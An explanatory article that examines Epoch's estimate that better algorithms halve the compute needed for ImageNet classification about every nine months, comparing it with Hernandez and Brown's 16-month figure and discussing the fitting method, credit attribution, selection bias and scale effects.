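# Epoch's "Revisiting Algorithmic Progress": the estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for ImageNet every nine months

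## What the nine-month figure measures

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less computation or data. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that better algorithms had halved the computation needed to classify photographs at a given accuracy about every nine months since 2012. The central estimate is 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months.

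Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research organisation that studies trends in AI, presented this work in a post on 12 December 2022, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. They also attributed roughly 45% of the field's gains to larger compute budgets, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more training data. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools the nine-month estimate with three others in a model of how AI might speed up AI research.

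### ImageNet, accuracy and compute

ImageNet contains more than 14 million hand-labelled images in over 20,000 categories. Most research uses a smaller part of it, ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training images. This smaller set comes from an annual contest that began in 2010. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), more than fifty institutions entered. Everyone used the same training images and the same test, so results from different laboratories could be compared.

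Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's first guess is the correct label. The contest used a more lenient score, top-5, which gives credit if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the contest with AlexNet, a neural network that has served as the baseline for this kind of measurement ever since. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, against 28.2% for the winner of 2010. By 2017 the winning error was down to 2.25% and the organisers retired the classification track, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was about 63%. (At one point Erdil and Besiroglu's paper gives it as 36.7, which must be the error rate.)

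The measurement has two parts, accuracy and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model. Compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Erdil and Besiroglu put AlexNet's training at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Counting operations rather than hours or dollars makes it possible to separate better algorithms from better hardware, because a faster or cheaper chip doesn't change the count.

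Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since some base year. If algorithms have become four times as efficient since 2012, a training run of 10^18 FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10^18 FLOP, the amount needed to get the same result with 2012 algorithms. The halving time is how long algorithmic progress takes to halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Effective compute doubles in the same time if training compute stays the same. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that measuring progress this way assumes a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which may well be false.

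### The 44-fold fall found by retraining

Hernandez and Brown (2020), two researchers at OpenAI, had already measured a halving time on ImageNet in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. To find how few operations newer designs needed to match AlexNet, they trained 15 open-source models, mostly with the settings that came with the code, and noted when each reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the level of the AlexNet they had trained themselves. They calculated each model's compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of epochs (full passes through that set) up to that point.

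The headline number can be recomputed from the epochs and operations per image each network needed to reach the target. AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image, and EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design, took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. The training set is the same size for both, so the ratio of their compute is (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39), or about 44. Most of the saving came from the number of epochs, which fell 22-fold, while the operations per image only halved. GoogLeNet needed more than twice as many operations per image as AlexNet, but was still 4.3 times as efficient overall because it reached the target in 8 epochs.

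Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute needed for ImageNet halved every 16 months on average from 2012 to 2019, and that Moore's law would have produced an 11-fold gain in hardware over the same years.

The 44-fold figure is less certain than it looks. The EfficientNet numbers came from its developers, by correspondence, and the best design that Hernandez and Brown trained themselves, a ShuffleNet, was 25 times as efficient as AlexNet. AlexNet also improved very little in the last third of its training, having reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs. If its training had stopped there, the estimate would have been 30-fold. A small change to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large a correction the network makes at each step, often raised the measured efficiency of the newer models by a factor of two to four. Hernandez and Brown disclose all of this and also list reasons why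 44 could be too low. One is that people had tuned only AlexNet for AlexNet-level accuracy and had tuned the newer designs for higher accuracy.

They also estimated how much effective compute had grown for the largest experiments, by combining their efficiency result with the growth in training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Multiplying that by the 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018 gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, an estimate they call speculative.

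### How the choice of target changes the answer

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a level of accuracy and track how the compute needed to reach it falls. Erdil and Besiroglu object that the result of this threshold method depends heavily on the level chosen.

Suppose a 2012 design reaches 63% accuracy with one unit of compute but never exceeds 75%, however long it trains, while a 2020 design reaches 63% with a tenth of a unit and 80% with fifty units. At a target of 63%, the old design needs ten times as much compute as the new one. At 80%, no amount of compute is enough for the old design, so the whole improvement is attributed to algorithms and the compute saving is infinite. Algorithms therefore appear more important when the target is harder. Erdil and Besiroglu find that estimated halving times differ by about a factor of ten between easy and difficult targets.

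Hernandez and Brown also worried about this and checked it briefly. For the accuracy of ResNet-50, a much better network from 2015, they found a halving time of 17 months, close to the 16 for AlexNet. This is some evidence against a large effect, but it comes from only one more target, which was already several years old by 2019. They also agree with Erdil and Besiroglu in principle more than the two headline figures suggest. Hernandez and Brown write that 44 may be a serious underestimate, because AlexNet did something no earlier system had done, and their method doesn't count the compute needed to scale up those earlier systems to match it, which might have been enormous.

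Erdil and Besiroglu fit one formula to models of many different accuracies instead of using a single accuracy target. They used the results that researchers published at the time for 124 models, rather than retraining them, and worked out the compute afterwards from each model's design and training.

One reason to use published results is that a design's relative efficiency can depend on scale. A sorting program whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the list can be slower than a cruder one on short lists, if it needs a lot of setup, and still be much faster on long ones. Neural networks may behave similarly. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy in which a miniature Vision Transformer, a modern type of image model, did poorly when limited to the compute of a 1989 network. Retraining modern designs just far enough to match AlexNet could therefore hide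 their advantages, whereas a published result shows a design at the scale its makers intended.

"Revisiting Algorithmic Progress" also gives two reasons for distrusting re-implementations in general. The accuracies reported for them seemed unreliable, and an old model rebuilt today runs on today's software libraries and compilers, so it may benefit from some of the progress it is meant to help measure. The second reason seems weaker than the argument about scale. A library that does the same multiplications faster saves time, but it doesn't change the number of operations, which is what both studies set out to count. The argument does apply where newer code makes the old model more accurate or quicker to learn. Hernandez and Brown suspected this of their AlexNet, which they believed started from better initial values than the original.

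Hernandez and Brown could hold most of the training settings fixed and count operations directly. Erdil and Besiroglu relied on published results, so they had to accept the settings each laboratory used and estimate the compute, which most papers didn't report.

### From halving times to yearly factors

Halving times are awkward to compare or to multiply, so it helps to turn them into yearly factors. If the halving time is T months, there are 12/T halvings in a year, and efficiency grows each year by a factor of

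2^(12/T).

Forecasters often prefer to measure progress in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. The yearly gain in OOM is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly factor, or 3.61/T, where T is the halving time in months. The table applies this formula to the published halving times. The papers themselves report only a few of the results.

| Halving time | Where it comes from | Factor per year | OOM per year | Factor over seven years |
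|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.55 months | Erdil and Besiroglu, fast end of interval | 10.4 | 1.02 | 13 million |
| 8.95 months | Erdil and Besiroglu, central estimate | 2.53 | 0.40 | 670 |
| 16 months | Hernandez and Brown | 1.68 | 0.23 | 38 |
| 24 months | Moore's law | 1.41 | 0.15 | 11 |
| 25.4 months | Erdil and Besiroglu, slow end of interval | 1.39 | 0.14 | 10 |

The central estimate of nine months implies about a 670-fold reduction in compute over seven years, some fifteen times the 44-fold reduction that Hernandez and Brown measured and rounded to a halving every 16 months. (Halving every 16 months would give a 38-fold reduction; a 44-fold reduction in exactly seven years is a halving every 15.4 months.) Erdil and Besiroglu call the two results consistent, which is right only in the sense that 16 months falls inside their interval. That interval runs from a 10-fold reduction over seven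 years to a 13-million-fold one, so very few results could have fallen outside it.

Erdil and Besiroglu describe algorithmic progress as more than twice as fast as Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. This is true of their central estimate, but at the slow end of the interval, progress is slightly slower than Moore's law.

Conversely, the halving time T, in months, is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study of language models, compares an earlier estimate of 2.83-fold a year, or a halving every 8 months, with its own figure of about 2.1-fold, or a halving roughly every 11 months. Economists tend to use natural logarithms. Tadepalli's pooled rate of 0.92 log points a year means a yearly factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5, which gives a halving time of about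 nine months, the same as Epoch's estimate for ImageNet.

### Solvers and chess engines

Studies of older kinds of software have mostly found gains of similar size from algorithms and hardware. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) concluded that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as hardware. But she picked areas with good records and, according to Hernandez and Brown, advised readers to treat the result as optimistic because problems with fast progress get more attention.

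Linear programming is the search for the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under a set of linear constraints. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) found that hardware became about 20 times faster over those two decades, while algorithms became about 9 times faster for ordinary linear programs and about 50 times faster for the harder kind in which some quantities must be whole numbers. The study also ran into the threshold problem, because the old programs could not solve many of the newer test problems in any reasonable time, and including those would have let the researchers produce any speed-up they liked. No program could solve one very large problem when it appeared in 2008, but one program solved it in 2009, which the paper describes as "infinite progress in the first year".

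Two comparisons of hardware and software progress in chess disagree. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that the 2013 version of the program Stockfish needed 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version, while affordable processors had become only about 8 times faster. These results, from very fast games, suggest that compute explains 30 to 50% of the improvement in playing strength. Tom Adamczewski, whose work Erdil and Besiroglu cite, found that hardware was about twice as important as software.

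*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compares the effects of hardware and software progress on SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. It tested solvers from 1996 to 2003 and from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer, with 200 problems and 15 minutes for each. The best old solver solved 73 problems on the old computer and 93 on the new one, while the best new solver solved 106 and 195. New hardware alone therefore added 20 problems and new software alone added 33, but the two together added 122. The software's contribution is 33 problems if it is upgraded before the hardware and 102 if it is upgraded after.

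## How the estimate is made

Laboratories published each image classifier using the compute they had at the time, and few people had reason to train a 2012 design with the compute available in 2020. As a result, no comparison of image classifiers is as complete as the SAT-solver comparison. Erdil and Besiroglu used their fitted formula to predict what the missing combinations of design and compute would have scored.

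### The dataset

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues had already collected much of the data for *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). They searched for preprints that reported results on standard benchmarks, read them, and recorded each model's accuracy, its publication date and what its developers disclosed about computation, which was often nothing. Of the 166 ImageNet models, 62 came with a count of operations and 43 with enough hardware detail to estimate one. Since 35 models had both, only 70 were usable for a study of compute.

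Erdil and Besiroglu extended this dataset. Their paper gives a figure of 124 models, while their post has "over a hundred" in one place and "a hundred" in another, which look like roundings of the same total. 124 is most likely the size of the extended dataset, since it matches neither the 166 of 2020 nor the 208 ImageNet models that Thompson and colleagues list in a 2022 revision.

"Revisiting Algorithmic Progress" includes at most three models from any one paper. Many papers report a family of networks that differ only in size, and without a limit one such family could outweigh a lot of other work. The dataset also leaves out re-implementations and networks that came from architecture search, in which a program tries many designs and keeps the best.

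It is hard to say how much compute a network designed by automated search took. Thompson and colleagues count the search as part of the training, but they note that others object, because a search can save more compute than it uses by producing a network that needs less compute to run. Leaving these networks out avoids the question but ignores one way in which methods improved. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network in Hernandez and Brown's comparison, came from such a search.

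### Estimating the compute

Where a paper described the network and its training schedule, Erdil and Besiroglu could count the operations:

training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × epochs × training images

A forward pass is the calculation that turns one image into a guess. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how to improve the guess. This takes two calculations for each layer, each about as large as the forward one. The first gives how the error depends on the layer's weights (its adjustable numbers). The second gives how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which is used in the calculations for the layer before it. One forward and two backward calculations make the factor of 3. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* treats this as a rule of thumb, since the first layer, for example, has no layer before it and doesn't need the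 second backward calculation.

Where a paper gave only the hardware and the training time, they used a different formula:

training compute = training time × number of processors × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their advertised peak speed that processors reach in practice. It is well below 1, partly because processors spend time waiting for data. Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed 0.3. Epoch AI recommends 0.3 for large language models but 0.4 for other networks, and measured values from 0.3 to 0.75 for image networks running on a single processor. An error of the same proportion in every model would not bias the estimated halving time, because the fit depends on how the models differ from one another, but an error that grew or shrank over the years would.

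Both formulas can be applied to AlexNet, so their results can be compared. Hernandez and Brown's figure of 0.77 billion operations per image appears to count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, so it corresponds to 1.54 billion FLOP. Multiplying this by 3, by 90 epochs and by 1.28 million images gives 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP. For the hardware formula, Thompson and colleagues note that AlexNet trained on two graphics processors for five to six days, and Epoch AI puts the typical speed of such processors in 2012 at 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP per second. At a utilisation of 0.3, two processors running for five and a half days perform 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 4.7 × 10^17 lies between the two results.

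Agreement this close is probably unusual. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the organisation's database of models, allows even "confident" estimates to be off by a factor of three in either direction. It also recommends counting operations over working from the hardware, which usually requires a guess about utilisation.

### The formula

The formula gives a model's predicted top-1 accuracy, P, as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1:

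P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α1 + αYear × (Year − 2012) + αcompute × ln(compute)

D = β1 + βYear × (Year − 2012) + βdata × ln(data)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1, so the predicted accuracy can't exceed 100%. C is the compute term and D is the data term. Compute and data are measured as multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet, and its predicted accuracy depends only on α1 and β1.

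Multiplying the two sigmoids means that a shortage of data limits what extra compute can achieve, and the other way round. Within C, though, algorithms and compute simply add up. Taking αcompute outside a bracket makes this easier to see:

C = α1 + αcompute × [ln(compute) + (αYear/αcompute) × (Year − 2012)]

The expression in square brackets is the logarithm of effective compute, with 2012 as the base year. (The paper at one point confusingly calls C itself "effective compute", though C also includes α1 and the factor αcompute.) A year of better algorithms therefore has the same effect as a fixed proportional increase in compute, however much compute is used and whatever the year. Erdil and Besiroglu chose a constant rate because they had too few models, most of them from later years, to estimate each year's progress separately.

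The formula is closely related to scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. When x is large, σ(x) is close to 1 − e^−x, so for an accurate model the predicted error is roughly

1 − P ≈ e^−C + e^−D.

Since C contains the logarithm of compute, e^−C shrinks as a power of compute, and e^−D shrinks as a power of the amount of data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a law of this general shape to language models in 2022. The approximation is poor for weak models. With the fitted coefficients, it puts AlexNet at 42%, while the full formula gives 61%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied the same approach to text.

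### Fitting it

Compute budgets grew through the decade, so a network from 2020 usually had both better algorithms and more compute than one from 2014. The fit can separate the two effects only because budgets also varied within each year. Networks from the same year with different budgets help estimate the effect of compute, and those from different years with similar budgets the effect of algorithms.

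Erdil and Besiroglu looked for the coefficients that made the published accuracies most probable. But very different sets of coefficients fitted almost equally well, so the data alone were not enough to choose between them. Priors centred on zero help narrow the choice. A prior is an assumption, made before looking at the data, about which values are plausible. Centring it on zero pulls the estimated coefficient towards zero, meaning no effect, unless the data support another value.

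The usual way of calculating standard errors was unreliable for the same reason, so the researchers used bootstrapping. They drew a random sample of models from the dataset, in which some models appeared more than once and others not at all, and refitted the formula to it. They did this 100 times and took their confidence intervals from the spread of the estimates.

| Coefficient | Estimate | What it measures |
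|---|---|---|
| α1 | 0.889 | compute term for AlexNet in 2012 |
| αYear | 0.159 | yearly rise in the compute term from better algorithms |
| αcompute | 0.154 | rise in the compute term per unit of ln(compute) |
| β1 | 1.783 | data term for AlexNet in 2012 |
| βYear | 0.019 | yearly rise in the data term from better algorithms |
| βdata | 0.063 | rise in the data term per unit of ln(data) |

For AlexNet, σ(0.889) is 0.71 and σ(1.783) is 0.86. Their product gives a predicted accuracy of 61%, close to the 63% it scored. By this estimate, compute limited AlexNet more than the number of images did. With 2012 algorithms, the predicted accuracy can't exceed 71% on AlexNet's compute, however many images are available, but it can reach 86% on AlexNet's images if compute is unlimited.

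### From coefficients to a halving time

Doubling a model's compute raises C by αcompute × ln 2, which is 0.154 × 0.693, or 0.107. A year of better algorithms raises C by 0.159. Algorithms therefore provide the equivalent of one doubling in 0.107/0.159 = 0.67 of a year, or about 8.1 months. Written out:

halving time in years = ln 2 × αcompute/αYear

The published figure of 8.95 months is longer than the coefficients in the table imply because it is the mean of the halving times from the bootstrap. Averaging halving times gives extra weight to resamples with slow progress. For example, if αYear/αcompute is 0.5 in one resample and 1.5 in another, the average ratio is 1, which gives a halving time of 8.3 months, but the separate halving times are 16.6 and 5.5 months, which average 11.1. Over eight years, the coefficients in the table compound to an efficiency gain of about 3,900-fold, whereas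 a halving every 8.95 months compounds to about 1,700-fold.

The paper also states that algorithms expand the effective compute budget by the equivalent of 100.96% each year. This percentage is αYear/αcompute, a logarithmic rate, so effective compute grows each year by a factor of e^1.0096, or 2.74. It therefore doubles, and the compute needed halves, every 8.2 months. If the percentage were an ordinary annual growth rate, the halving time would be about 12 months.

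The 95% interval for this rate, 24.60% to 215.18%, converts to halving times of 3.9 to 33.8 months, which doesn't quite match the published interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. Perhaps the two intervals come from separate sets of resamples. With only 100 resamples, the two or three most extreme values at each end determine the interval, so its ends could easily differ this much between sets.

Thompson and colleagues had already obtained a similar rate from a simpler formula. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of compute, and as a check they added a yearly trend. They found that three years of better algorithms were worth about as much as ten times the compute, a halving time of just under 11 months. The coefficients in their 2022 revision give almost the same answer. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on the two sigmoids, but it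 isn't independent because the datasets overlap. Thompson and colleagues also suspected that the trend might be a better description of how little compute researchers needed to match existing results than of how they reached new ones.

### Dividing the credit

The share of the improvement that came from algorithms depends on the halving time and on how much compute and data grew over the same period. It also depends on the order in which one adds the causes, as it did for the SAT solvers.

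Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging each cause's contribution over every possible order. For the SAT solvers, software adds 33 problems when it is counted first and 102 when hardware is counted first. The average is 67.5 of the 122 extra problems, so software gets 55% of the credit and hardware 45%.

Erdil and Besiroglu applied the same method to the accuracies their formula predicts. The following example uses their coefficients but is not in their paper. The training data stay the same throughout, and the figures are predicted top-1 accuracies.

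| | AlexNet's compute | 1,000 times AlexNet's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 algorithms | 0.607 | 0.750 |
| 2020 algorithms | 0.784 | 0.840 |

If the algorithms improve first, they add 0.177 (from 0.607 to 0.784). If they improve after compute has grown, they add 0.090 (from 0.750 to 0.840). The average is 0.1335. Compute adds 0.143 if it grows first and 0.056 if it grows second, an average of 0.0995. Algorithms therefore account for 57% of the total gain of 0.233, and compute for 43%. The algorithms' share is larger because, with these coefficients, eight years of algorithmic progress have the same effect as increasing compute about 3,900-fold, while compute in the example grew 1,000-fold. If compute had also grown 3,900-fold, the shares would have been close to equal.

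The paper makes this calculation for eleven pairs of well-known networks, with data as a third cause. Algorithms account for roughly 25 to 70% of the improvement, and compute accounts for 30 to 55% in most pairs. The table shows six of the pairs and splits the contribution of algorithms into the parts that work through the compute term and through the data term. ResNeXt-101 is a successor to ResNet-50, BiT-L is a large network pretrained on extra images, and the two ViT networks are Vision Transformers.

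| Pair | Algorithms, through compute | Algorithms, through data | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 60% | 5% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 65% | 6% | 29% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 38% | 5% | 44% | 12% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 36% | 6% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 28% | 6% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 21% | 4% | 50% | 25% |

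The post's summary divides progress into 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data, which is close to the result of comparing AlexNet (2012) with ViT-H/14 (2020). Other spans of years give quite different splits. The shares hardly change if the calculation uses log-odds, a scale on which a gain from 90 to 95% counts for more than one from 60 to 65%.

The estimate attributes most of the improvement in the early years to algorithms, and a larger share in later years to compute and data. The formula assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress, so the larger early share doesn't mean that algorithms improved faster then. Their share is larger between AlexNet and ResNet-50 because compute budgets had grown relatively little by then and the training set had not grown at all.

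The paper divides algorithmic progress into two kinds. Compute-augmenting progress has the same effect as adding compute, for instance by letting a network learn the same thing in fewer epochs, and data-augmenting progress has the same effect as adding training images. The paper finds that compute-augmenting progress accounts for 4 to 11 times as much of the improvement as data-augmenting progress, which the post summarises as more than 75% of all algorithmic progress. In the worked example above, treating the two kinds as separate causes attributes 51% of the improvement to compute-augmenting progress, 6% to data-augmenting progress and 43% to compute itself.

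The estimate for data is much weaker than the other, partly because more than half of the models trained on the same images. The paper estimates that effective data grew by 37.64% a year, again as a logarithmic rate, with a 95% interval from −46.95% to 134.46%. Because the interval includes zero, there may have been no data-augmenting progress.

Erdil and Besiroglu also note that the advantage of compute-augmenting progress seems to shrink over time, from 11 times between AlexNet and ResNet-50 to about 7 times between AlexNet and ViT-e. They suggest that such innovations became less important as budgets grew. The shape of the sigmoid is enough to produce this pattern, because σ(C) gets closer to 1 as C rises, so each further year of the same progress adds less accuracy.

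## How to check the estimate, and where it can go wrong

Erdil and Besiroglu published their dataset and code, so anyone can rerun the fit with different assumptions and see how much the halving time changes. The published coefficients show several weak points in the estimate, and later studies of the same method show others.

### Precision

The 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months is wide but may still be too narrow. Erdil and Besiroglu found that very different sets of coefficients fit the data almost equally well, so for 2 to 5% of the resampled datasets, depending on the version of the formula, the best-fitting set was far from the main one. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the results at each end, so whether it includes these rare results is partly luck.

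The labels on the intervals are also inconsistent. The intervals in the coefficient table are labeled 95%, but the text twice describes the bootstrap intervals for the coefficients as 90%. The interval for αYear, 0.028 to 0.212, is lopsided around the estimate of 0.159, so it almost certainly comes from the bootstrap. The interval for the halving time is labeled 95% throughout, but it comes from the same kind of procedure. If it is actually a 90% interval, the 95% interval would run from about 3 to 31 months, assuming a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale.

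The formula also assumes a constant rate of progress, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against treating that assumption as a finding. Suppose the halving time was 6 months for the first four years and 18 months for the next four. That gives 8 halvings and then about 2.7, an average of one every nine months. But progress in the last four years was only half as fast as that average.

More than half of the models trained on the same 1.28 million images, which makes it hard to tell progress in using compute from progress in using data. The halving time depends only on the compute term, so if some of the yearly improvement belongs in the data term, αYear is too high and the halving time is too short. Models that used more data usually trained first on a larger and different collection of images, which isn't equivalent to having more ImageNet images. One of the two researchers replied to readers of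 the post that they had tried to allow for this difference, but the fit was no better.

### Separating better algorithms from larger budgets

Compute budgets grew as algorithms improved, so the fit relies on differences in budget between models of the same year to separate the two effects. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories decide how much to spend on a large run after trying their methods in small experiments, and that some laboratories have better methods than others in the same year. The formula includes the year but not the quality of each laboratory's methods.

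If laboratories with better algorithms also use more compute, the fit attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from algorithms. It then overestimates the compute coefficient and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress. The opposite happens if laboratories with better algorithms use less compute, for instance because a laboratory that is already ahead sees no need to use more.

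Whitfill tested the argument on *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the study that applied Epoch's approach to text. He kept its real publication years and dataset sizes, invented results in which efficiency grew by 45% a year, and then estimated the growth rate from them. The estimate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quality of algorithms and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that the sizes of these errors depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ, but says the problem affects almost all estimates from observational data.

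Rearranging his result gives a simple way to apply it to ImageNet:

estimated rate + h = (true rate + h) / (1 + λ)

Both rates are logarithmic, h is the yearly growth in the logarithm of compute, and λ is the extra log efficiency that goes with each extra unit of log compute among models of the same year. The published coefficients give an estimated rate of 0.159/0.154, or 1.03. Suppose compute grew 1,000-fold in eight years, so that h is 0.86. If a network with ten times the compute of its contemporaries typically had algorithms 1.8 times as efficient (λ = 0.25), the true halving time would be 5.5 months. If its algorithms were typically 1.8 times less efficient (λ = −0.25), it would be 15 months. These figures are rough because they treat the compute term as the whole formula, but they show that a modest correlation between compute and efficiency is enough to close the gap with Hernandez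 and Brown's 16 months.

The direction of the error for ImageNet is unknown. An experiment that varies compute while keeping the algorithms fixed could give a clue, since it removes the selection. For language models, Whitfill notes that such experiments give an exponent for data of about 0.37, while the observational study found about 0.04. Taken at face value, the study overstated progress about ninefold, though he calls this a first-pass argument and says the results could differ for many other reasons.

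A similar comparison is possible for images. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained Vision Transformers with 5 million to 2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on up to 3 billion images. For networks fine-tuned on ImageNet, Zhai and colleagues fitted the following curve to the best results at each level of compute:

error = 0.09 + 0.26 × (compute + 0.01)^−0.35

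Compute here is measured in core-days on one of Google's chips. The exponent of 0.35 is more than twice the 0.154 that Erdil and Besiroglu found, but the two numbers measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that they underestimated the effect of compute. Zhai and colleagues increased the data and the size of the network along with compute, so their exponent includes the benefit of all three. They also subtracted an error floor of 9%, whereas Epoch's formula allows the error to fall to zero. Their curve follows the best runs, while Epoch's describes typical published models.

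Epoch's coefficient can't be 0.35. Over eight years in which compute grew 1,000-fold, compute and algorithms together raise the fitted compute term by 2.34. With a coefficient of 0.35, compute alone would raise it by 2.42, so better algorithms would have contributed nothing. But Hernandez and Brown retrained models and found that better algorithms had saved a lot of compute.

A fairer comparison, which neither paper makes, is between the errors that the two formulas predict. The table starts from points on the Vision Transformer curve and doubles the compute. The last two columns use Epoch's coefficients for a 2021 network trained on 3 billion images.

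| Compute, in core-days | Fall in error on the Vision Transformer curve | Epoch's formula, compute doubled | Epoch's formula, compute and data doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 2.5 points | 1.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 to 200 | 1.1 points | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.5 points | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |

The formulas roughly agree for large runs, but for small ones Epoch's underestimates how much compute contributes. This is weak evidence that the true halving time is somewhat longer than nine months. The evidence comes from one family of networks, and Zhai and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for others.

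Whitfill suggests two better remedies. Researchers could randomly assign compute or algorithms in experiments, or look for something that changed laboratories' budgets without affecting the quality of their algorithms. A chip shortage that hit only some laboratories might qualify.

### The gap between 9 and 16 months

Erdil and Besiroglu offer two reasons why their halving time is shorter than the 16 months Hernandez and Brown estimated. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low target, which makes algorithmic progress look slow. Their own estimates for different targets don't support this. The last column below is a recalculation from their published coefficients, for a network in 2020 trained on the same number of images as AlexNet.

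| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Published halving time | Recalculated halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 6.8 months |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 5.8 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months | out of reach |

Erdil and Besiroglu's table implies that the low accuracy target doesn't explain the gap between their estimate and Hernandez and Brown's, though they don't draw this conclusion themselves. AlexNet scored about 63%, and at that level the table implies a halving time of just under 8 months. If the low target were the reason for the gap, the figure should be close to 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also found no such effect, as their harder target gave 17 months.

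The close match between the two columns also suggests that the published halving times are predictions from the fitted formula, not separate measurements. In that case, the claim that the choice of target can change the answer tenfold depends on the 88% row alone, since the halving time changes by a factor of only 1.4 between targets of 60% and 84%. With AlexNet's number of images and 2020 algorithms, the formula gives at most 87% accuracy, however much compute a network uses. Near such a ceiling, a slight improvement in the use of data saves an enormous amount of compute.

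"Revisiting Algorithmic Progress" also suggests that its estimate differs from Hernandez and Brown's because the old networks they retrained benefited from faster software libraries. But faster libraries don't change the number of operations, which is what both studies count. Hernandez and Brown list better use of graphics processors among the gains their method leaves out.

Faster libraries could affect Epoch's estimate only through the compute figures calculated from hardware and training time, which often assume that training ran at 30% of the hardware's peak speed. If better libraries raised the actual share over the years, newer networks used more compute than those figures show, and so look more efficient than they were. This effect is too small to explain the gap between a halving every 16 months and one every nine months. Over eight years, the slower rate gives 6 halvings and the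 faster rate gives 10.7. To create the extra 4.7 halvings, the share of peak speed would have to rise about 26-fold, but from 30% it can rise at most 3.3-fold.

So neither explanation works, at least if we take the published numbers at face value. The difference could come from the kind of selection Whitfill describes, or from the settings in the retraining study, which changed measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. It could also be chance, since 16 months is well inside Epoch's interval.

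### Improvements that depend on scale

Epoch's formula uses the same compute coefficient for every design. But the miniature Vision Transformer did poorly on a 1989 compute budget, which suggests that how much compute a better algorithm saves can depend on scale.

Some of what looks like progress over time may therefore come from growing compute budgets. Suppose a new design is as good as an old one at AlexNet's compute, but has a compute coefficient 1.2 times as large. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies its efficiency relative to the old design by 10^0.2, or about 1.6, so at 1,000 times AlexNet's compute it is about 4 times as efficient. Because budgets grew over time, a formula with one shared coefficient tends to attribute this gain to the passage of time, even though the new design offers no gain at AlexNet's scale.

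Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for such effects in language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its components one at a time with older versions. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains from the newer components would have given 21.7-fold, but the combined gain at this small scale was 7.9-fold because the improvements partly overlapped.

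They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced, at several sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extending these trends to the compute used by leading models in 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain from the switch to Transformers. They estimated a further 3.7-fold gain from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more data, a change that also matters more at large scale. All the other changes in their reconstruction together gave a 2.6-fold gain.

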